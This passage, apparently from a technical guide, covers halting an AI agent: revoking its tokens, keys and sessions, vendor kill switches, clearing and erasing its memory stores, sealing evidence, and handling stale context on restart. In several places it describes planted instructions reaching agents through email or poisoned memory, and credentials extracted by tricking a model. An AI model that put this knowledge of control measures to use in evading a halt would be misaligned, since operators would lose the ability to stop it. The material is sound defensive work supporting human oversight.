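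Another option is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, argues that time limits work poorly for fast agents. A credential good for 20 payments limits the damage to 20 payments, however late the revocation arrives. If several servers accept the credential, they need a shared counter to enforce the limit.

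### Revoking each kind of access

The order matters, because skipping one step can undo another:

1. **Stop new tokens.** The operator disables the agent's registration with the authorization server. Some agents log in with credentials of their own and need no refresh token, so if the operator only revokes their tokens, they can log in again and get more.
2. **Revoke refresh tokens.** Otherwise, any program with a usable copy may keep getting new access tokens, and the one-hour limit never takes effect. Even if the first step blocks these tokens for now, they may work again when someone re-enables the agent.
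3. **Revoke access tokens.** If the service can't do this, the operator has to block the agent at the service itself or wait for the last token to expire.
4. **Delete API keys.** An API key is a fixed password for a program. It often has no expiry date and doesn't depend on the authorization server, so the first three steps have no effect on it. Someone has to delete it at each service.
5. **Close open sessions.** A database normally checks a login when a connection opens, so an existing session can continue after an administrator disables the login. Closing the session first doesn't work either, because the program can reconnect while its login is still valid.
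6. **Disable scheduled jobs and hold queued messages.** These often run under another program's account, so revoking the agent's credentials doesn't stop them. A job that runs at 2 a.m. might even start a new copy of the agent. The operator should disable the jobs before dealing with the queue, or they may refill it. Holding the messages is better than deleting them, since they show what the agent had requested.
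7. **Withdraw the helpers' rights.** A helper with its own token no longer needs its parent's, and may have jobs, sessions and helpers of its own.

The first step should be to suspend the agent's identity, not delete it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that revoking an agent's access doesn't destroy the records of what it did.

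These steps require a list of everything the agent can use, and few companies are likely to have one. *Always-On Agents* found almost no research on retiring tokens once an agent's authority lapses, or on recording which credential allowed which side effect. The harness could build the list by logging each credential, session and job when it creates it.

Withdrawing permissions as the agent finishes with them also leaves fewer to revoke in an emergency halt. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that grants access to a file for one step of a task and withdraws it when that step is finished. In its example, an agent needs a second source file to pass a setting from one part of a program to another. The system grants access to the file when the agent reaches that step, and refuses a later attempt to reuse the permission.

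A credential that someone failed to revoke can cause problems again when the agent restarts. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents in sandboxes, reduces this risk by issuing new credentials at each restart and invalidating the old ones, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### Refusing old work where it arrives

Zhu and Wang give each grant of authority a generation number so that a halt can stop work another system has already accepted. At a halt, the issuer retires the current number, so nobody can create or pass on rights under it. Each service that can make changes then installs its own rule against the old number. If a service accepted a request before its rule took effect, it issues a receipt so that the operator can account for the request.

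They tested which of these measures stops a late change. A worker process scheduled a change, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then attempted it anyway. When the cancellation was the only measure, the service accepted the change in both runs. It also accepted the change in the one run where the issuer had retired the number but the service had no rule. With the rule in place, the service refused the change in all four runs, including one after a restart and one with a process that had loaded its records before the halt.

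These few runs, which used a simulated service on one computer, show that the check made where the change happens is decisive. They do not measure how often real agents leave such work behind.

Zhu and Wang also allow three answers to whether an agent's authority has ended: yes, no and unknown. If a service can neither list the agent's pending work nor refuse it, the answer remains unknown however long the operator waits. A company's control panel should then show "unknown", because a green light after a timeout would only mean that nobody had found any pending work.

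### What the standards cover

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that supports both should cancel the related access tokens when it revokes a refresh token. Because this is not mandatory, an operator has to find out in advance whether a particular server cancels them.

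Some details of RFC 7009 are awkward in an emergency. The request must include the token and come from the program that received it. If the only copy was in the harness's memory and the operator has killed the harness, nobody can make the request. The server also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just revoked, so an operator who pastes the wrong token will think the revocation worked. A successful revocation may also take time to reach all the servers.

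*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a newer proposal, does not require the token. A security tool identifies a user, and the authorization server revokes all of that user's refresh tokens and requires a new login. Revoking access tokens is still optional because self-contained ones may be impossible to revoke. The success reply means only that the process has begun, although a server may send a second notice when it finishes. If the invoice agent works under a clerk's account, this command would also log the clerk out on every device.

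Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, propose revoking tokens by agent. The operator names the agent, gives a reason and chooses how many levels of helpers to include. The command can also suspend the agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions, which would suit a read-only fallback. The reply lists the agents affected, the number of tokens revoked and any failures. The proposal is much closer to what an operator needs, but it is a first draft with an empty security section, and it was due to lapse on 29 October 2026 unless renewed.

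More established work relies on credentials that expire quickly. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, recommend short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. They call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents and say that the model must never have access to credentials, since an attacker could trick it into revealing them. According to the draft's listing, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

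A service that accepts self-contained tokens still needs a way to learn that a token has been revoked before it expires. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of its Shared Signals Framework and Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). These let a login provider notify other services that it has ended a session or that a credential has changed. A service that receives the notice can reject a token that would otherwise have been valid for another 40 minutes.

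The weakness of a CAEP signal is that the receiver may or may not act on it, as Parecki points out, whereas his proposed command has required results. Kasselman and colleagues would require receivers to stop using revoked tokens and saved approvals without undue delay. Tulshibagwale (2025), chief technology officer of SGNL, a company that uses the standards itself, says in *Why CAEP matters now* that adoption is growing. He names Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. But the signal doesn't help the invoice agent's company if its bank doesn't receive it, so the company should test it with each service.

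### Two commercial switches

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, has a kill switch for AI agents that controls whether they can get new access tokens. According to Okta's support page, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server by hand. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones "remain valid until expiry" unless the administrator also revokes them. Completing only these three steps could therefore leave the agent with access for another hour. If other agents use the same authorization server, disabling it presumably stops them from renewing their tokens too.

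Alarms do not trigger Okta's switch automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps, and says it plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, an agent's access can last for the time staff take to respond plus the remaining life of its tokens.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, puts its switch in a gateway that agents' traffic passes through. According to MuleSoft's marketing page, an operator can stop a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account. All of the gateway's model proxies, the programs that relay requests to models, then reject the agent's traffic, and other agents reject its requests. The switch also records who intervened and what the intervention affected.

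A *Restore* command reverses the stop and returns the agent to its exact previous state. MuleSoft argues that this makes operators more willing to act on a suspicion, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. This is an advantage, but after an attack the restored state may include the attacker's instruction.

The sources are less clear about what MuleSoft's switch does to credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that it blocks any credentials the agent needs, while MuleSoft's page describes blocked traffic and doesn't mention revoking tokens. If the switch only blocks traffic, a script that connects directly to the bank with an API key will keep working. A company could then reasonably use both products, the gateway to stop the agent within seconds and the login system to remove its access.

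### Credentials and helpers that agents share

If ten agents use the same API key, revoking it to stop one of them stops all ten, and the bank's log can't show which agent made which payment. The company could first give the other nine a new key, but the faulty agent would keep making payments in the meantime.

Giving each agent its own account solves this problem, as it does for the switch to read-only. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version in which secure hardware creates a key for each service the agent uses. The service links the key to a person's account but can revoke it without affecting the person's own login.

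Shared helpers are harder to deal with. Suppose the invoice agent and an expenses agent both use a helper that reads scanned documents. If the company halts the invoice agent and revokes everything below it, the expenses agent loses its helper. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, therefore propose revoking the delegation from one agent to another, and not the helper itself. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the one the company withdraws, the agents that should lose access are

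*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to some original source of authority, and the backslash means "without". The formula gives the agents that were connected before the withdrawal but not afterwards. The document reader isn't among them, because it is still connected through the expenses agent.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on records from 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph. In all 320 withdrawals where a helper had another parent, their rule preserved the helper, while revoking the whole branch cut it off. Revoking only within one organisation's systems left access in place in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the results show how the methods fail but don't measure how often companies will run into the problem.

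An operator who withdraws several delegations at once has to calculate their combined effect. If the company halts both the invoice and expenses agents but considers each separately, it will find each time that the document reader still has another parent, and leave it running. In tests on random networks, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

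The company should also revoke the shared helper itself, and accept the disruption, if the helper may have received a planted instruction from the halted agent. Even when the helper is safe, Zhu and Wang would let it continue a job only if a source other than the halted agent independently authorises that job.

Some helpers may not appear in the company's records, because certain kinds of token let an agent make a more limited copy for a helper without contacting the issuer. The helper can then do the same for another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved". Services can check every link, but longer chains take longer to check. *Agent Authenticator* limits the problem by requiring that a helper's permissions expire no later than its parent's. A company could also forbid helpers from delegating, so that the list of agents to revoke stays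 short enough for a person to check.

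## Where working memory is kept and how it is cleared

An agent without credentials can't make payments, but the conversation that caused it to misbehave still exists, usually in several copies. People use "clearing" that memory to mean either leaving the old text out of the next request to the model or deleting every copy of it. Here, "clearing" refers only to the first, and "erasing" refers to the second.

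For a safe state, working memory only needs to be cleared, so that the old conversation doesn't influence the next run. Erasing the stored data is a separate step that protects privacy and secrets such as passwords. A company that starts a new conversation has cleared the memory, even if the old transcript is still on disk. Deleting the transcript erases most of the data, but the memory isn't cleared if the harness still loads an overlooked notes file at startup.

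Telling an agent to forget may not clear its working memory. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of such requests, points out that an agent with its whole transcript in the prompt has no memory store to edit. The harness keeps sending the text, so "deletion" only means that the model follows an instruction to ignore it.

### The stores

| Store | Who holds it | Survives killing the harness? | Can it influence the next run? | How to remove it |
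|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation in the harness's process | The company | No | No | End the process |
| Transcript on disk | The company | Yes | Yes, if the harness resumes the conversation | Start a new conversation to clear it, delete the file to erase it |
| Checkpoints | The company, often in a database | Yes | Yes, if someone resumes from one | Block resuming, then delete them |
| Scratch files | The company, or the provider if it runs the tools | Usually | Yes, if the agent opens them | Delete the folder |
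| Queued messages | The harness or a separate queue | Only if the queue is stored outside the process | Yes, as new input | Hold and copy them, then empty the queue |
| Helpers' contexts | Whoever runs the helpers | Yes, if they run separately | Yes, through the results they return | Stop each helper and remove its transcript |
| Persistent memory files | The company or the provider | Yes | Yes, often from the first request | Restore an earlier version or delete them |
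| Vector database | The company or an outside service | Yes | Yes, when a search finds the text | Delete the entries and rebuild the index |
| Conversation stored by the provider | The provider | Yes | Yes, if the harness refers to it | Delete it or let it expire |
| Model server's key-value cache | Whoever runs the model | Yes, if the server runs separately | No | Let the server discard it, or restart the server |
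| Prompt cache | The provider | Yes | No | Let it expire |
| Provider's logs | The provider | Yes | No | Let them expire |

The transcript is usually the most important store of working memory. In Joshi's model of a harness, it is an append-only log from which the harness can rebuild everything else. Deleting an index therefore achieves little if the transcript remains.

Queues and restart markers are easier to overlook. Some harnesses store messages that arrive during a run so that a restart doesn't lose them, and one of those messages might be an instruction to the invoice agent to continue with the remaining invoices. Joshi also warns about the marker a harness leaves so that it can continue after a crash. If the marker survives a deliberate stop, the harness resumes the stopped work when it restarts.

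A helper can begin with a copy of its parent's whole history. If the invoice agent read a planted instruction before starting the helper, clearing only the invoice agent's context leaves the instruction in the helper's.

Claude Code, for example, keeps these stores in several places on a single machine. According to Anthropic, it writes transcripts in plain text, including any file contents and command output that pass through a tool, and by default deletes most of them after 30 days. Its automatic memory files have no such limit. A purge command deletes a project's transcripts and automatic memory but leaves the scratch folder, which is elsewhere on the disk, and any heap snapshots, which are copies of the program's memory that a user has made to diagnose a fault. These snapshots contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held at the time.

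A user can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts. The company then has less to erase, but much less evidence after a halt.

### Persistent memory and its copies

A new conversation starts without the old transcript, but the harness still loads persistent memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text documents that the company's hosted agents can read and, by default, write to across sessions. Anthropic warns that an agent could write a planted instruction into a store and that later sessions would treat it as trusted.

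Every change to a memory saves a copy called a version. Deleting a memory clears it but leaves its versions in place, normally for 30 days, and Anthropic keeps recent ones for longer. After a halt, an operator can use them to see when the bad text appeared and restore an earlier version.

Anthropic offers three other ways to deal with unwanted memories:

- **Redacting** a version removes its text but keeps the record of who changed it and when.
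- **Archiving** a store makes it read-only and prevents new sessions from using it.
- **Deleting** a store removes all its memories and versions.

Archiving is the best first step after a halt because it preserves the evidence and keeps the store out of new sessions. Archiving is permanent, so after a false alarm the operator has to copy the good memories into a new store. The operator also has to end any session already using the archived store, because Anthropic doesn't support removing a store from a running session.

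Agents often write new memories from old ones, which spreads the old text to more places. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), traces of one item can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has written for itself, shared stores and audit records.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a summary preserves something deleted from the original. They planted random strings such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in users' messages, had a memory system summarise the conversations, and then removed the strings from the messages. In 50 test cases with each of two models, the string was still recoverable from a summary about a fifth of the time, roughly as often as with no deletion. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages reduced this to zero, as did removing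 the string from the summaries or replacing it with a redaction mark.

Vector databases store each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that an agent can search by subject. Some clear a deleted entry without erasing it. They mark the entry so that the agent's searches no longer return it, but leave its embedding in the index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reconstructed content from these leftover embeddings, and a single pass of about 31 milliseconds per record did nearly as well as much longer processing.

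Some systems copy a memory when they delete it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that the delete operation in one version of mem0, an open-source memory system, writes the old text into a history table.

Their own system, Linera, encrypts every memory, so that the company can destroy keys instead of hunting for copies. Each incoming message has its own key. The key to a summary depends on the keys to everything the model saw when it wrote the summary:

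*K*(summary) = *H*(*K*(message 1), …, *K*(message *n*), *s*)

Here *s* is a secret value for that summary, and *H* is a function whose result nobody can compute without all of its inputs. Destroying one message's key makes every summary based on that message unreadable, along with any summaries of those summaries. This also works on copies in forgotten backups.

Ameur and colleagues gave a simulated attacker every stored file and the keys that remained after deletion. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets that users had asked the system to forget. Giving each memory an independent key reduced the number only to 67, because the secrets survived in summaries, while Linera reduced it to zero.

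Linera also destroys a lot of harmless text. If someone forgets a fraction *p* of all messages, a summary written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. For a summary written from 130 messages, with 1% of all messages forgotten, that is 0.99^130, or about 27%. In the experiments, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the derived memories when the model wrote them from whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time.

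After an attack, the company may want this wide loss, since it can't easily tell which summaries the planted instruction influenced. But Linera can't delete copies that have already left the system.

The original may also be somewhere the agent can read it again. Anthropic gives the example of Claude working in Slack, a workplace chat service. Deleting a Slack message leaves it in any transcript that already includes it, and the message stays in Slack if only Anthropic's data is deleted. If a planted instruction reached the invoice agent by email, someone has to quarantine that email too, or the agent may read it again.

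### Caches and leftover data

A model calculates a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to process later tokens. The server holds these numbers in a key-value cache during the request. A prompt cache keeps them longer, so a later request can skip the same calculations.

A prompt cache can't undo clearing. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the server reuses cached work only for the unbroken stretch, from the start of the request, that matches an earlier request. If the harness deletes a planted instruction in message 40 of the invoice agent's conversation, the server reuses its work through message 39 and processes everything after that from scratch.

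The cache delays erasure because the numbers it holds are computed from the text, and someone who obtained them might be able to reconstruct part of it. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory for five minutes by default, or for an hour if the customer pays more, and each use restarts that period. OpenAI says its prompt cache may store the numbers in encrypted form on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours.

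Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), some of which have leaked leftover data. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that on some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, one program could read what another had left in a fast part of the chip's memory. One AMD card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a task. The researchers used the flaw to listen in on another user's chat with a model on the same machine.

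GPU makers fixed the flaw unevenly. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. According to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, Imagination updated its drivers and firmware, and Qualcomm released a patch for some devices. Apple's iPhone 15 appeared safe, but the M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable on the day of the disclosure. A company that runs models on its own older hardware should check that the hardware has the fix. The flaw affected only the erasing of working memory, because it never put old text into an agent's next request.

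### What providers keep

Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's equivalent page give the following periods for companies that build on their models.

| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived conversation state | Message threads: up to 1 hour after last use | Background responses: about 10 minutes if the customer turns storage off |
| Longer-lived conversation state | Hosted agents' transcripts: until the customer deletes them | Stored responses: at least 30 days; conversations: until the customer deletes them |
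| Uploaded files | Until deletion or a set expiry date | Until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Prompts and replies kept for safety monitoring | At least 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 30 days by default, longer if law or safety requires it |

Deleting data doesn't always remove it at once. OpenAI, for example, takes 30 days to remove deleted vector stores from its servers. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it.

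Local deletion may also leave a copy with the provider. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation review its staff's use of Claude. Where it captures Claude Code sessions from users' machines, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default. In these cases, an employee who runs the purge command could reasonably but wrongly believe that the conversation is gone.

Some customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies after answering. Features that need storage, such as uploaded files, still keep their own data. Zero retention is also harder to get for the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies from Claude Fable 5 and its successors for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests, though it offers eligible customers a temporary exception. OpenAI's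 *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) raises the same concern and previews automated safety checks that work across interactions and are meant to be compatible with zero retention.

A company using one of these models under the standard terms therefore can't complete an erasure on the day of a halt. It can still clear the agent's memory that day, because the provider's safety logs don't feed into later requests.

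### Evidence and sealed copies

A wipe also destroys most of the evidence about what went wrong. The invoice agent's transcript might show which email contained the planted instruction, what else the agent read and which payments it had started. Without the transcript, the company may not be able to tell an attack from a model's mistake, or find out which other agents read the same email.

NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), the US standards agency's current guidance on incident response, recommends that organisations collect data about an incident, keep it unaltered and preserve a clear record of its origin. It also recommends checking backups before restoring from them, which is equally necessary for an agent's checkpoints.

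Investigators traditionally collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first. Brezinski and Killalea set out this "order of volatility" in RFC 3227 (2002), which runs from a processor's registers and cache through memory, temporary files and disks to archived backups. A company could adapt it to an agent as follows:

1. The harness's process memory, including any queue that exists only there.
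2. Conversations that the provider stores briefly, such as message threads, as far as the company can retrieve them.
3. Scratch files, which the operating system may delete at a restart.
4. Transcripts, checkpoints, memory files and vector databases.
5. Backups.

The key-value cache is more volatile than any of these, but customers generally can't copy it from a provider's servers, and it would add little to a complete transcript. Live memory can be worth capturing if the company runs the model itself. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) captured memory while people chatted with locally run models, because their prompts may never be written to disk.

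RFC 3227 advises against shutting a machine down before the evidence is saved, which conflicts with the instinct to kill the harness. An operator can often pause the harness process or its virtual machine instead. A paused harness starts no new calls, and investigators can still copy its memory.

The usual way to clear working memory without losing evidence is to copy the state, seal the copy and then clear the original. An investigator seals the copy by calculating its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and recording the hash separately. The copy then goes into encrypted storage that logs every access and that only named people can open.

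Neither the agent's account nor its helpers should have access to that storage. If the copy were in the project folder, the next run could find it in a search and read the planted instruction again. An agent with write access could also damage the evidence. Investigators who want a language model to help them read the transcript should use one without tools that can change anything or send data out, because the planted instruction might work on that model too.

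A sealed copy of the transcript can still contain passwords that passed through a tool, so the company should replace those passwords even if it trusts everyone who can open the copy.

### Duties to keep and duties to erase

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. An invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants normally would. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them, so companies need to check which date now applies.

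Default settings may keep records for much less than six months. If a company's only record of a high-risk agent were in Claude Code's transcripts, the 30-day clean-up could delete it five months too early.

After a serious incident, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Clearing the only copy of a faulty agent's memory without informing them first could well break this rule.

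However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and bars companies from keeping it longer than they need it. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when the law requires the company to keep the data or the company needs it for a legal claim, but these don't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case it becomes useful.

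Companies can reduce the conflict by separating the record of events from the text. A log could leave out an email's text but still show that the agent read the email at 14:02 and requested a payment at 14:03. The AI Act requires a record of events, which need not always include full conversations. Anthropic's redaction feature similarly removes a memory's text but keeps its history.

The sealed copy needs an expiry date and a named person who can extend that date for an investigation. If the copy has its own encryption key, destroying the key makes the copy and all its backups unreadable.

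### Testing with a planted string

A company can test whether its clearing procedure works by planting a unique string, halting the agent, restarting it and searching the next request for the string:

1. **Plant the strings.** The tester puts a different random string in each store, such as a user message, a tool result, a scratch file, a memory file, a queued message and a helper's conversation. If one turns up later, it shows which store leaked.
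2. **Let the agent work.** The run should be long enough to trigger compaction and to create checkpoints and new memories.
3. **Halt, clear and restart.** Staff follow the same procedure they would use in an emergency.
4. **Record and search the requests.** A small program between the harness and the model saves the exact bytes of each request, and the tester searches them for every string.

Asking the model whether it remembers the string is a much weaker test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini refused every prompt that imitated a debugging command, even when plainer questions got it to reveal the same stored strings.

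*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's memory can still contain enough to work out a deleted secret, even when the assistant usually fails to answer questions about it. The researchers deleted every message that stated a secret, along with everything derived from those messages. An assistant that searched its memory by whole sessions then answered questions about the secret correctly in 17% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers gave the same models the surviving related records directly, the models worked out the secret in 97% to 99% of cases.

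The byte search can miss text that still reaches the model. If the provider stores the conversation, the request may contain only an ID, while the model receives the full text. The tester should therefore check that the new request doesn't refer to any earlier conversation. The search also can't read encrypted reasoning of the kind Codex sends back to OpenAI, so the harness should drop it when clearing memory.

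An agent may search its memory only when a task calls for it, so one request without the planted text doesn't show that the memory was cleared. The test should include a few tasks on the same subject as the planted text and check every request they produce.

Summaries can also preserve the meaning of a text without its exact wording. In one of Ameur and colleagues' experiments, a small model copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 14 of 35 planted secrets, but it preserved the topic for 22. To catch such traces, the tester can compare the restarted agent's first request with that of a newly installed agent given the same task. The tester needs to explain every difference apart from details such as the date.

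The tester should also run the procedure once without the clearing step. If the strings don't appear in the requests during that run, the test can't detect a failure. Joshi uses the same precaution when recording a harness's requests, planting small mistakes to make sure the recording catches them.

To check that the memory was erased, the tester can search the company's disks, databases and backups for the same strings. The search has to include deleted database entries and compressed files, which an ordinary file search would miss. Nobody outside the provider can search the provider's servers, so for copies held there the company has to rely on the published retention periods and its contract.

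## Stale and contaminated context after a restart

When an agent restarts after a halt, text from before the halt may be stale (no longer true) or contaminated (carrying an error or a planted instruction into later steps). But the same text contains the limits people set on the agent and the record of what it has already done, so leaving it all out causes other mistakes.

### Facts that have changed

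If a clerk pays invoice 1042 during the halt, the lookup from before the halt still shows it as unpaid in the agent's conversation, and the agent may pay it again without checking.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. They altered a fact in the documents, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original. This left the wrong version in the agent's context and the right one in the folder. The table shows how many of the 40 each model answered correctly.

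| What the agent had to work with | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old text only | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The old text and a notice that a file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The old text and a list of changes it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Context in which the harness had corrected or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the documents never changed, so the old text caused the errors. The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. A harness that restarts an agent with its old conversation should therefore make the agent repeat its lookups before acting, because an agent can easily ignore a warning that things may have changed.

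Liu and colleagues chose changes that were likely to produce a wrong answer, so these figures don't show how often old text misleads agents in ordinary work. Their repair system, Concord, corrects tool results but not the plans, summaries and decisions that the agent based on them. If the invoice agent wrote "1042 is still unpaid, pay it next" before the halt, correcting the lookup leaves that sentence in place. Concord also watched only local files that agents edited with one particular tool, so a harness would have to check with the bank to detect the clerk's payment.

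### Approvals and plans from before the halt

An approval can lapse while the text recording it stays the same. If a manager approved a batch of payments on Friday and a supplier's bank details changed over the weekend, the agent that restarts on Monday still has "approved" in its conversation history. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that doesn't let the model decide whether an approval is still valid. The system rejects approvals that are out of date, already used, or tied to a plan that has since changed.

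The same system decides what may continue after a process dies. In one test, the researchers stopped a database migration at three points, five times each. A new process allowed the next piece of work in all five runs that had saved a record of the finished migration. It blocked that work in the five runs where nothing had changed yet, and in the five where the database had changed but the record was missing. In those last five runs, blocking delays work that was ready to continue, because the new process had no record that the migration had finished.

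Restarting from the newest checkpoint can also restore unapproved work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later an experimental edit that fails a required check. Resuming from the latest save restores the failed edit. The earlier version is a better starting point if its approval still applies.

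A halted agent's conversation usually ends in the middle of a plan. The invoice agent's conversation might end with a list of 11 more invoices and the note "continue with 1043". A model that reads this is likely to continue, especially if the conversation doesn't include the order to stop.

Joshi warns that the harness can make the same mistake on its own if its crash marker remains after a deliberate stop. He lists this as something he has reason to believe but has not tested. The failure is worrying because nobody has to ask for the restart. A server that reboots overnight to install updates could restart the invoice agent while the clerk who stopped it is asleep. A harness can prevent this by saving the stop order and checking for it before looking at any crash marker.

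Replies from the old run may also arrive late. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) deals with this by giving each attempt its own one-time identifier. In a test, the researchers killed a worker before it replied, and a second worker finished the task from the same checkpoint. When they submitted a reply under the first worker's identifier, the system rejected it. The test covered only one planned interruption with no external side effects, but the method is simple and would keep a helper's late reply out of the new conversation.

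### Calls with no recorded result

If the log contains calls with no result after a restart, the harness has to insert text into the conversation in place of each missing result. The wording matters because an agent told that a payment "failed" will probably try it again. Joshi's rule is to write "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or to refuse new messages until a person has settled what happened.

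Halting an agent can also put false information in its context. When someone halts the invoice agent while a payment is waiting for approval, the harness withdraws the approval request. Joshi found that a harness may then report the call as "denied, do not retry". The agent could then tell the supplier that the company had refused to pay, although nobody had made that decision. He recommends separate messages for a call that never started, a call that started but didn't finish, and a call whose approval request was withdrawn without anyone refusing it. His own harness, however, labels even calls that never started as "outcome unknown" after a crash, which is safe but leads to unnecessary checks.

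*Agent libOS* (2026) sets out when a harness may say that a call did not run:

- If the log contains no intention to make the call, the call never went out.
- If the log contains the intention and the system can prove that it had not begun sending, it can abandon the call.
- If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown until the service itself provides evidence.

A timeout, a missing reply or a dead process proves nothing either way, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse outside effects.

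How much a check helps depends on when the fault interrupts the task. Sah and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four workflows, counting only runs in which the model could do the task when no fault occurred. When the fault came before any change, plain retrying and checking first both succeeded about 77% of the time. When the change had gone through and only the reply was lost, retrying succeeded in 43% of runs and checking first in 75%. When the fault left the change half made, retrying never worked, and checking first worked in 26% of runs. All of those successes came from one cloud workflow, where the agent could see the half-finished state and had a safe way to continue. The researchers added the check-first method after their main study, so its advantage needs confirming. A check also can't find a request that is still on its way, as Li's simulated payments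 showed.

### Errors that breed more errors

A model's own earlier mistakes can lower the quality of its later work even when the outside world hasn't changed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with simple arithmetic. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then supplied one word at a time and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They marked an answer correct if the model had added the newest number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

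The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Such errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, removing the history helped, while asking them to check their work solved only part of the problem.

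Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a related weakness when they split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code across several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average across 15 models, and the two reasoning models declined about as much as the rest. The models tended to guess the missing details early and then rely on their guesses.

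One of the study's follow-up tests resembles the choice a company faces after a halt, between continuing the old conversation and starting a new one. At the end of the conversation, the researchers restated all the details and let the model try once more, which raised GPT-4o's average score from 59% to 77%. With the same details in a new conversation, it scored 91%, so the old conversation seems to have lowered its score by 14 points.

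Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to recover 92–100% of their single-message performance, though they report that frontier models still have the weakness.

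In tests from 2026, newer models still carried errors forward, but the strongest did so much less. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models hard problems along with a wrong solution, and told them to check it before writing their own. On 60 competition maths problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, fell from 51% to 18%.

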